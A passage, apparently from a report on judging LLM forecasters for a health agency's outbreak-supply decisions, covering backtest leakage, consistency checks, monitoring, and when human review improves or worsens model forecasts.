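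Measuring an imperfect hit rate is also slow. To estimate a hit rate of 0.8 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the agency needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.1² ≈ 62 outbreaks,

or 13 years. If the forecaster caught four of five outbreaks in its first year, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 28% to 99%. The false-alarm rate is much quicker to measure, because each year has about 475 outbreak-free cases. If the forecast called for a shipment in 10% of them, one year would put the true rate between roughly 8% and 13%.

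One year might still be enough to show that using the forecasts saves money compared with never shipping. With a false-alarm rate of 13%, they would do so if the hit rate was above about 27%, and the lower end of the interval is 28%. This conclusion is fragile because it assumes that outbreaks are independent, but the agency could reach it a decade before it knew whether the hit rate was closer to 70% or 90%.

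### Evidence from other places and events

Ten similar agencies that pooled their records could collect 62 outbreaks in about 16 months. But a pooled hit rate of 0.8 might come from rates of 0.86 in nine regions and 0.30 in the tenth. Yuan and colleagues' pooled bound has a similar weakness because it assumes that their three types of question group are equally common. One type made up only 369 of about 3,500 approved groups, and its error rate could still be as high as 5.82%. An agency that relies on a pool should therefore check whether the outbreaks in its own districts fit the pooled rate.

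The agency could also test the forecaster on a more common event, such as a district's case count passing a low alert level. If alerts were ten times as common as outbreaks, there would be 48 a year. This helps only if forecasters that are good at predicting alerts are also good at predicting outbreaks. *Pitfalls* finds little evidence that performance on current benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. It cites a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which half came from a single database of armed conflict and fewer than 5% were about healthcare or biology. The agency should score alerts and outbreaks separately, since a combined average could hide poor outbreak forecasts.

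### Backtests and leakage

A backtest could cover decades of outbreaks in a few days. The main danger is leakage of later information through the choice of questions, the search results or the model's training data.

The choice of questions for a backtest can leak their answers. *Pitfalls* gives the example of somebody asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can deduce that she died before then, because the question could not otherwise have been resolved yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had similar flaws.

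Datasets built from old news reports have a related bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such dataset included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which no forecaster would have thought to ask beforehand. The agency can avoid both problems by including every district and month in a past period, whether or not there was an outbreak.

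Search results are harder to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100 web pages for each of 393 resolved questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything from after the date the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Leaks were more common for older questions, whose pages had had more time to change.

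The filters failed in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023 because its owners had kept updating it. A 2016 article appeared beside a link to news from 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 revealed an answer because it listed no war.

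El Lahib and colleagues then tested an LLM on 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer. It scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that leaked major information, a difference 13 times the 0.01 margin. The difference is probably smaller in a normal backtest, which mixes leaked pages with many clean ones, but even a small fraction of it could decide whether a model passes.

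Many developers try to remove leaks with a second filter. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that uses an LLM to block pages with later information before the forecaster sees them. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter. An LLM found leaks in 137 of them (1.37%), and human reviewers confirmed all 137. The reviewers also checked 1,000 of the other results and found no leaks, so by the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the results the LLM didn't flag could still contain leaks.

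The agents that Liptay and colleagues tested saw between 50 and 300 search snippets per question. Even at a leak rate of 1.37%, an agent that saw 50 snippets per question would see at least one leak on about half its questions if leaks were spread evenly, though most leaks might not reveal the answer.

Filtering can also introduce bias. If an updated page originally contained misleading evidence, removing the page prevents a mistake the forecaster might have made at the time. Saved copies of the web avoid this problem, but somebody has to make them before the outcomes are known.

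To check for leakage, Lu collected news for another 130 questions on the day each one opened. The models' scores on these questions did not differ significantly from their scores on the main set, and Lu suggests that summarised news may be less prone to leakage. But the two sets were too small to show this, because the comparison would probably have missed leakage that improved the main score by 0.03.

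### What the model remembers

A model may also know the outcome from its training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's information becomes unreliable, but *Pitfalls* warns that a model may know about later events. The researchers told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was later than the stated one of October 2023, and it then gave the correct date of a November 2023 meeting between presidents Biden and Xi, though it might have guessed the date from earlier reports. The paper considers a model's release date a safer limit, as long as nobody later adds new facts to the model's standing instructions. Murphy adds that larger models memorise more, so the risk is greatest for the most capable ones.

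In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The questions fell into two groups, those resolved before every model's cutoff and those resolved after every model's cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the groups. The share ranged from 33% on politics and geopolitics questions to 91% on business questions.

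To test whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both. This is good evidence that memory explains much of the gap.

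Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal this kind of leakage. Murphy scans the reasoning for mentions of later events. But when Li, Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on models trained to reason at length, they found no such mention in 98.8% of the written reasoning. These models still scored 0.097 better on questions whose outcomes they might have remembered, a larger gap than the other models' 0.067.

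The safest backtest therefore uses only events from after the model's release. For a model released six months ago, that leaves two or three outbreaks in the agency's districts. Older events can still help rule out bad models, because leakage usually improves scores. A model that misses many past outbreaks, even though its training data may have included them, is unlikely to do better on future ones.

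### Checks that need no outcomes

Users can check whether forecasts are logically consistent without waiting for outcomes. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten such checks and measures each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts.

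More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores, but the relationship depended on the consistency check. The correlation was as high as 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. Part of the relationship may exist because better models do better at most tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for LLMs, also correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores (0.38 and 0.55).

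A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate; one that gives 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but found no reliable improvement in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested two methods that removed all the measured inconsistencies. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of probabilities improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while using an LLM without special training to remove the inconsistencies worsened it by 4.0%. Their own method, which trains a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, improved the score by 9.3% even though it left some inconsistencies.

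Failing a consistency check is stronger evidence than passing one, since contradictory forecasts cannot all be right. But a general check may be too lenient for a low decision threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a district will have an outbreak and a 97.5% chance that it will not, which implies a 2.5% risk. This pair would pass the check that Paleka and colleagues use. But the agency's threshold is 2%, so it would ship on the second answer and not on the first. The agency could also check that both answers lead to the same decision.

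### When the model changes

Few LLM forecasters will stay the same for 13 years. Paleka and colleagues could not rerun a forecasting system published in 2024 because it depended on a Google News service that was no longer available. Li and colleagues, who ran the Polymarket tests, note that companies also retire old versions of their models.

A new version of a model may forecast better or worse than the old one. When Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the research and instructions the same, the Brier score improved by 0.009. In the Polymarket tests, the newer Claude Opus model scored 0.009 worse than the older one. Both differences were statistically significant, and each is nearly as large as the 0.01 margin. A model that meets the requirement could therefore fail it after an upgrade.

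The agency could run a model on its own computers so that no company could retire it, but websites and search tools would still change. When the agency replaces a model, it can run the old and new versions together for a few months and see how often their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 2% threshold. If they often do, the old version's record is a poor guide to the new one. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the record still applies, because most of it would come from districts where nothing happened.

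Once a forecaster is in use, the agency can monitor its hit rate with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running score. For example, each missed outbreak might add two points and each detected outbreak subtract one, with the score never falling below zero. If the score reaches five, as it would after three misses in a row, the agency investigates.

| True hit rate | Average number of outbreaks before an alarm | Time at 4.8 outbreaks a year |
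|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58 | 12 years |
| 0.7 | 22 | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 months |

If the hit rate is still 0.8, the agency would have a false alarm about every 12 years. If the hit rate falls to 0.5, the agency would take an average of 20 months to detect the fall, and the forecaster would miss about four outbreaks in that time. With a lower alarm level, the agency would detect the fall sooner but have more false alarms.

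Monitoring can detect some software faults much faster, because these faults change the forecasts before any outbreak happens. With the hit and false-alarm rates assumed earlier, about four of the 40 districts should be above the 2% threshold in an average month. If all 40 are above it, or none are above it two months in a row, someone should check the system immediately.

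## Does human review improve LLM forecasts?

An organisation that can't prove that its LLM forecaster is accurate enough may ask a person to check each forecast before anyone acts on it. Whether this helps depends on whether the revised forecasts are compared with the person's own or with the model's. Suppose an analyst at the health agency has a Brier score of 0.15 when working alone, the model scores 0.10 alone, and the analyst scores 0.12 when free to revise the model's forecasts. The revised forecasts are better than the analyst's own but worse than the model's, so someone could cite the same experiment for or against human review. The agency already has the model, so it needs to know whether an analyst's changes would improve on 0.10.

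### Does a model help a person?

In one study, LLMs made ordinary people better forecasters, even when the advice was deliberately poor. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six questions about future events and an LLM to consult throughout. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. One group's LLM was told to follow habits of superforecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking its own reasoning for errors. Another group's was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

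People who used either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One question produced extreme results, and without it the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, so it is only weak evidence that the quality of the advice mattered. The poor assistant may have helped because it was more capable than the control group's model and, unlike that model, would discuss probabilities.

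The researchers expected weaker forecasters to gain the most. They also expected the group's combined forecast to be less accurate, because people who follow the same advice may make the same mistakes. They found no consistent evidence of either effect.

The study is a limited guide to current systems because LLMs were poor forecasters at the time. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4 did not forecast significantly better than a forecaster with no information. If a model matches the best human forecasters, laypeople may forecast most accurately by copying it. The reported gains are also relative to other people, so they don't show whether participants forecast better than their assistants would have alone.

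### Does a person help a model?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision.

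These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few can have involved anything like a current LLM forecaster. But the pattern is discouraging for an agency whose model already forecasts better than its analysts. To improve the model's forecasts, an analyst has to recognise its errors, and someone who is worse at forecasting is probably also worse at recognising them. ForecastBench has an example with the roles reversed, in which simple LLMs saw the market price and made it less accurate by adjusting it.

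*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well people and LLMs could predict which of 30 US technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were raising money in autumn 2025, their outcomes were still unknown, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. People and LLMs used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each LLM compared every pair of projects in both orders, and its ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won. A group of 346 managers from Prolific each made a few of the same comparisons, which were combined into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on camera, without digital help.

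In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matched the order of money raised, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best LLM | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

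Adding the best investor's judgement lowered the best model's score from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person making the final check adds noise to forecasts better than their own.

The study doesn't test human review directly, because nobody saw a model's ranking before giving their own. The researchers combined the rankings with a formula afterwards. An investor who had seen Gemini's analysis might have changed only the few rankings they had good reason to doubt, or changed many that were right. People and models also had the same summaries, which removed one of the main reasons to consult a person, that they may know something the model doesn't.

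The comparison also puts the combination at a disadvantage, because the researchers identified the best model only after they knew the results. The average correlation for 19 of the LLMs was about 0.51, not far above the best investor's 0.45. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated at only about 0.54 with their rankings in the first. An organisation choosing in advance could therefore have picked a much weaker model than Gemini, and a second opinion might then have helped. But the organisation would also have had to choose an investor in advance, and the worst of the three did no better than chance. With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063).

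The managers did much better by another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Several LLMs scored between 83% and 89%. The managers were poor at ordering the mediocre projects, which matters little to someone who wants to back a few large successes. A test of human review can therefore give the wrong answer if it uses an average score that doesn't reflect the decision.

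### When professionals adjust forecasts

Companies have long asked staff to correct statistical forecasts by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. At each company, software forecast product demand, and planners could then change the forecasts. These adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests planners were too optimistic about sales.

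The difference in size is probably because planners make large changes when they have specific news, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer. Small changes may more often be reactions to random movements. At a health agency, the optimistic mistake would be to lower the forecast probability of an outbreak. If this led the agency to cancel a shipment to a district that then had an outbreak, it would cost the agency 49 units.

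The planners' success may not carry over to LLM forecasts, because the software they corrected used only past sales, while an LLM can also read about holidays and promotions. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an LLM makes the adjustments that planners used to make. The researchers, who work for the travel company Trip.com, tested it on ticket sales for one Chinese air route around the Spring Festival. The statistical forecast for the holiday had an average error of 263% of actual sales, and the LLM's corrections reduced this to 33%, mainly by using sales from the same holiday in earlier years. This is a single example from the system's developers, but it suggests that LLMs can already apply some of the knowledge that once made human adjustment worthwhile.

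*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two retail studies with mixed results for people working with AI forecasts. In a large field experiment by Revilla and colleagues, fully automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecast covered a short period, while human adjustment helped in stable conditions over longer periods. This doesn't fit the common view that people are most useful when conditions are volatile. Fahse and colleagues studied a bakery business where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also led to lower sales. Someone who understood the business might reasonably have accepted less accurate forecasts to avoid running out of bread.

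### When a second forecast is certain to help

Even a perfectly rational person may be unable to benefit safely from a model if they don't know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when they can. Let θ be the quantity to forecast, h the person's forecast and m the model's, each measured as a deviation from its average. The person's forecast is already calibrated, so without the model the best prediction is h. With the model, the person can predict h + bm, where b is the weight given to the model. Compared with using h alone, this changes the mean squared error by

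b²Var(m) − 2b Cov(θ − h, m).

Var is variance, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first term is the error added by the model's variation. The second is the reduction in error if the model's forecast tends to be high when the person's is too low. Unless the covariance is zero, a person who knows it can choose a weight that reduces the error. This weight is negative if the covariance is negative.

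A person who doesn't know the covariance may choose a weight that makes the forecast worse. Byun and Wilder therefore look for a weight that helps whatever the model's true quality, within the range the person considers possible. They split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(θ − h, m) = u Cov(θ, m) − Cov(h, m | θ).

Cov(θ, m) measures how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. It is multiplied by u, which is Var(h | θ)/Var(h), the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise, so a model can help more when the person's forecasts are noisier. The last term is the covariance between the person's errors and the model's.

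Suppose the person is confident only that Cov(θ, m) is at least some positive number δ. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the last term is zero or negative, so subtracting it leaves a total of at least uδ. A small positive weight on the model is then certain to help.

If the errors are positively correlated, the model tends to repeat the person's mistakes, which may cancel the benefit. Let γ be the largest error covariance that the person considers possible. Some positive weight is certain to help if and only if

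γ < uδ.

The largest reduction in mean squared error that the person can count on is then (uδ − γ)²/Var(m).

For example, suppose the person's forecasts explain half the variation in outcomes, so u is 0.5, and δ is also 0.5. If the outcomes and the model's forecasts both have a variance of 1, the person working alone has a mean squared error of 0.5.

| Largest error covariance (γ) | Equivalent correlation | Guaranteed reduction in error |
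|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.23 | 24.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 4.5% |
| 0.25 or more | 0.58 or more | none |

Byun and Wilder show that the same condition is enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund an experiment. The person follows their own judgement unless the model's forecast would justify a different decision even under pessimistic assumptions about the forecast's quality.

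Their baseline is the person working alone, but the algebra also works with the roles reversed, so that h is the forecast of a well-tested model and m is the opinion of a reviewer whose skill nobody has measured. For a calibrated model, u is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model doesn't explain. If the model explains 90% of it instead of half, u falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With the same δ, the shared error must then be less than a fifth as large to guarantee that the reviewer's opinion helps. Using an unproven reviewer therefore becomes harder to justify as the model improves.

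### Do people and LLMs make the same mistakes?

Byun and Wilder found that human and LLM errors were positively correlated in both sets of forecasts they examined. The correlation was 0.96 between GPT-5 and expert forecasters on 181 ForecastBench questions. It was 0.22 when humans and the smaller GPT-5-mini forecast the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

The ForecastBench figure is doubtful. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Superforecasters do far better elsewhere on the benchmark. Telling GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable" forecast, opposite in direction to those of typical forecasters, cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216. Both results suggest a fault in the data, perhaps in how the researchers matched forecasts to outcomes. A fault that affected both human and LLM forecasts would also make their errors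 look more similar than they were.

Human and LLM errors are still likely to be positively correlated, because even good forecasters share errors caused by chance, and people and LLMs read much of the same news. The correlation of 0.22 on the survey experiments is more credible. On those experiments, a cautious combination of human and LLM forecasts had 3% less error than the human forecasts after calibration.

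The same contrarian instruction produced a more useful second opinion on the survey experiments. It made GPT-5-mini's own forecasts about 23% worse but changed the correlation with human errors from 0.22 to −0.34. The combined human and model forecasts then had 6% less error than the calibrated human forecasts alone. A less accurate forecaster can therefore add more to a combination, so an agency shouldn't judge reviewers only by their individual accuracy. However, this was the only one of 12 prompt changes that produced a negative correlation.

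### Averaging instead of reviewing

An organisation can combine human and model forecasts without letting anyone change them. Alur and colleagues tested this with the AIA Forecaster by taking a weighted average of its forecasts and prediction-market prices, which reflect the judgement of many bettors. For each question, they calculated the weights from past results on the other questions. The table gives Brier scores.

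| Questions | Model | Market | Combined | Weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 on politics, economics and technology | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On the larger set, the model was less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts still improved on the market's. The scores imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the model's errors and the market's, so a combination can help even when errors aren't independent, as Byun and Wilder's first formula shows. Alur and colleagues could use past outcomes to estimate how much weight to give the model, whereas a reviewer usually has to guess.

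This result comes from the developer's own backtest, and the 1,610 questions cover only 322 markets, each at five dates. On the smaller set, the average was slightly worse than the model alone. That set had only 76 questions, so the best weight was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 42% to 100%). Averaging can therefore make a good forecast worse, particularly if the organisation has too few past results to set the weights. Byun and Wilder found that weights estimated on one group of topics worked well on some new topics and badly on others.

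Another way to combine forecasts is to let people and programs bet against each other. Chakravorti and colleagues had them bet on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The programs, which were not LLMs, were trained on 402 earlier attempts to repeat studies and used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. The human bettors came from the relevant fields and could read the whole paper.

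The mixed markets did as well as or better than markets of programs alone in four of six fields, all but marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so this is weak evidence about any one field. The people also had information that the programs lacked, and each had only $25 to bet on a finding, which limited how far one mistaken person could move the forecast, whereas a reviewer who can replace a forecast has no such limit.

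### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. It can make people follow bad advice or overlook a problem because the computer raised no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task missed more of the events the aid failed to flag than people without one.

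Careful review is hard to sustain when mistakes are rare. In 1,000 forecasts, the agency's model recommends no action 893 times, and only two of those are missed outbreaks. An analyst who approved all 893 unread would be right 99.8% of the time. An analyst who checked them would have to read more than 400, on average, to find one mistake. That gives analysts little reason to expect a missed outbreak and few chances to practise recognising one.

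If several analysts see the same forecast before giving their own, they may all repeat its mistakes. Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make a crowd's combined judgement worse. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. The design of the software may matter too. According to Csaszar and colleagues, an experiment by Camuffo and colleagues found that the design determined whether people evaluated an AI's advice critically or delegated the decision to it.

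People can also trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

This could easily happen at the health agency, where the low threshold means most shipments are wasted even though the forecasts save money. An analyst who sees the waste may conclude that the model is too alarmist and start cancelling shipments. Opinions about models also go out of date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median expert expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2030 and the median member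 of the public expected it by 2033. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably already matched that score.

### Who took part in the studies

The people in these studies differed in expertise, and many never saw the model's forecasts.

| Source | People | Did they see the model's forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Online participants | They could ask for it |
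| Csaszar and colleagues | Online managers and three investors | No |
| Byun and Wilder, ForecastBench | Expert forecasters | No |
| Alur and colleagues | Prediction-market bettors | No |
| Fildes and colleagues | Companies' own planners | Yes, from statistical software |
| Chakravorti and colleagues | People from the relevant academic fields | They saw a price that the programs influenced |

None of these studies asked expert forecasters to review a current LLM's forecasts and then compared the revised forecasts with the originals. The evidence that people forecast better with an LLM comes from lay participants, and the best evidence that professionals can improve a computer's forecasts comes from demand planning before LLMs were in use. Neither is a sound basis for predicting what a superforecaster, or an epidemiologist who knows the districts, would add to a model that is already as accurate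 as the best human forecasters.

### The case for routine review

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues for "Superforecasters plus AI". It reports that many forecasters think AI does well on questions with plenty of data but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse and context matters. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, told the New York Times that when conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition." Hatch's argument is only partly convincing, because human forecasters also learn from the past and LLM forecasters can search for the latest news. Good Judgment has not published a test showing that its forecasters improve an LLM's forecasts by reviewing them.

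The argument that people have private information is stronger. An epidemiologist may hear from a nurse about deaths that no report mentions yet and that an LLM could not find by searching. Specific news like this probably prompted the planners' successful large adjustments. But the epidemiologist could also give the nurse's account to the model and ask for a new forecast. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that in settings like theirs people may contribute most before and after the forecast, by choosing the question, gathering information and deciding what to do. Nobody has shown whether the epidemiologist would do better to add the new evidence and rerun the model or to adjust the probability directly.

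A reviewer may also catch faults that take no forecasting skill to recognise, such as a model confusing an academic programme with a trucking show or giving every district exactly 50%. Ordinary errors of judgement are harder to find. Liptay and colleagues' experts found a significant reasoning error in fewer than one in five of the bad forecasts they examined, so a reviewer would have had little to correct in the rest.

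Accountability is a reason to involve people even if they don't improve accuracy. If a district runs out of supplies during an outbreak, its residents can demand an explanation from an official and have the official removed, but they can't do this with an LLM. Laws may also require human oversight. However, an official can take responsibility for the decision to ship supplies without being able to change the LLM's probability. Leaving the forecast unchanged would also let the agency check later whether the official's departures from it had helped.

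### The case against it

The main argument against routine review is that a reviewer less accurate than the model will often replace good forecasts with worse ones. Review also takes time, and even a perfect reviewer could save the agency only 0.197 units per forecast, the difference between the 0.207 it spends using the model and the 0.01 it would spend with perfect foresight. If checking a forecast costs more than about a fifth of the price of a shipment, reviewing every forecast will cost more than it saves.

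Overrides also have to meet a demanding standard. Sending supplies to districts where the model advised against it is worthwhile only if more than 2% of the shipments reach an outbreak. Among the 893 combinations of district and month for which the model advised no action, the outbreak rate is 0.2%. The reviewer therefore has to find places with about nine times the average risk in this group. A nurse's report of unexplained deaths might identify one, but a vague sense that the model underestimates the risk probably wouldn't.

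Cancelling shipments is riskier. A cancellation saves 1 unit but loses 50 if the district has an outbreak. About 7.5% of the model's 107 shipments go to districts with outbreaks, so cancelling shipments at random would lose the agency an average of 2.7 units per cancellation. A reviewer who cancelled 50 shipments and was wrong about only one would just break even.

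## Which forecasts should a person check, and how?

A person should check a forecast when the check is likely enough to change the decision to justify the cost of checking. The health agency makes 40 forecasts a month, and reviewing every one could cost more than it saves. To choose which ones to review, the agency needs to estimate what each review would be worth.

### What a review is worth

Suppose the model gives a district a probability p of an outbreak. If the agency acts on that forecast, its expected cost is C, the price of a shipment, or pL, the expected loss without one, whichever is smaller. A review replaces p with a revised probability q. If the revised probabilities are accurate, the review is worth

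V = min(C, pL) − E[min(C, qL)],

where E is the average over all the results the review might have. The agency should check the forecast when V is greater than the cost of the analyst's time plus any harm from the delay.

A shipment costs the agency 1 unit and an outbreak without one costs 50, so the agency ships when the forecast is above 2%. Suppose the forecast is 1.5%, and a review has a 30% chance of raising it to 4% and a 70% chance of lowering it to about 0.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, these results average 1.5%, as they should if the original forecast used the available information well. Without a review, the agency does not ship, and its expected loss is 0.75 units. With a review, it has a 30% chance of shipping, which costs 1 unit, and a 70% chance of not shipping, which leaves an expected loss of about 0.21 units. The average loss is then 0.45 units, so the review is worth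 0.3 units.

The agency does not need to check the exact value of a 40% forecast that a review might lower to 25%, because it would ship at either probability.

| Forecast | Possible results of the review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% or 55%, equally likely | 0 |
| 40% | 10% chance of finding a fault that lowers it to 0.5%, otherwise 44% | 0.075 |
| 3% | 1% or 5%, equally likely | 0.25 |
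| 1.5% | 30% chance of 4%, otherwise 0.4% | 0.30 |
| 0.2% | 1% chance of 10%, otherwise 0.1% | 0.04 |

If a review costs 0.1 units, only the 3% and 1.5% forecasts are worth checking. The 40% forecast might still be worth a quick look for gross faults.

These values are upper limits because they assume that the analyst's revisions are right. If the analyst raised 30% of the 1.5% forecasts at random, those districts would still have a 1.5% risk, and each added shipment would cost 0.25 units more than it saved. The average review would lose 0.075 units, before counting the analyst's time. The agency can estimate a review's value by counting in its records how often reviews moved similar forecasts across 2% and how often outbreaks followed.

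Delay matters most when the forecast is above the threshold. Suppose supplies prevent 1 unit less harm for each day they are late. Holding back a shipment for a week would then increase expected harm by 2.8 units in a district with a 40% risk, nearly three times the cost of the shipment. A week's delay would also cut the value of reviewing the 3% forecast from 0.25 units to 0.075. It would cut the value of reviewing the 1.5% forecast only from 0.30 to about 0.22, because the agency would not have shipped without the review. The agency can therefore ship at once to high-risk districts and use most of its review time on forecasts somewhat below 2%.

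### Refusing and deferring

Computer scientists have for decades studied a similar choice called the reject option, which lets an automatic system decline to decide. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites Chow (1970) for the trade-off between errors and rejections. In the basic version, the system declines when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. Declining hard cases can make error on the rest very low. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) cites an image classifier that reached near-zero error on the pictures it labeled.

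For the agency, let r be the cost of referring a case to an analyst who always makes the right decision. If the forecast p is below 2%, the system would otherwise not ship, which loses an avoidable 49 units with probability p, so it should refer the case if 49p > r. If p is above 2%, the system would otherwise ship, which wastes 1 unit with probability 1 − p, so it should refer the case if 1 − p > r. If r is 0.5, the analyst receives every forecast between about 1% and 50%.

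That range includes the 40% forecast because the rule assumes that the person can find out whether an outbreak will happen. That assumption may be nearly true when someone checks a blurred photograph, but not when they check a forecast of next month's outbreaks.

Learning to defer drops this assumption. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) defines the loss as the model's error when the model decides and the person's error when the model defers. A hard case therefore goes to a person only if the person is likely to do better. Suppose a tenth of the agency's forecasts concern flooded districts. The model's expected expense is 0.72 units per decision there and 0.15 elsewhere, which gives its usual average of 0.207. Analysts working alone would average 0.50 in flooded districts and 0.30 elsewhere. They do worse than the model overall, but sending them only the flooded districts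 would save 0.22 units per decision there, before paying for their time.

Forecasts for districts where local staff have unpublished information are also good candidates for checking. The agency could hardly use its own data to learn the best rule for choosing which forecasts to check. Even if flooded districts had outbreaks three times as often as others, it would see only one or two outbreaks a year in them.

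### Disagreement

Disagreement between models or runs may show that one of them has found evidence the others missed. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested disagreement as a signal for when to involve people. Three LLMs received the same search results for 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and decided whether each event had happened. On 47% of the questions, all three agreed with high confidence, and 97.87% of these answers were right. Overall accuracy was 83.43%, so the models' combined vote was right on only about 71% of the other questions. Kota proposes automatically settling the questions on which all three models agree with high confidence and sending the rest to people.

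Agreement between models is probably less reliable for forecasts than it was for Kota, whose models could look up many of the answers. It is even less reliable for rare events. Three models that never predicted an outbreak would always agree and be right 99% of the time, but would miss every outbreak. An analyst would also have to check about 21 forecasts a month if the agency referred the same share as Kota did.

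Repeated runs of one model may give similar forecasts simply because they have the same input. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), an LLM made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between responses and 4% was between repeated calls. Runs that search separately can differ more. For example, only one of Murphy's five runs found that a website used static map images. The agency could refer a district to a person when the average forecast is below 2% but at least one run is above 2%. This would catch the earlier case in which only one run in ten found a worrying laboratory report. A supervisor LLM, like the one used by Alur and colleagues, could first try to resolve the disagreement.

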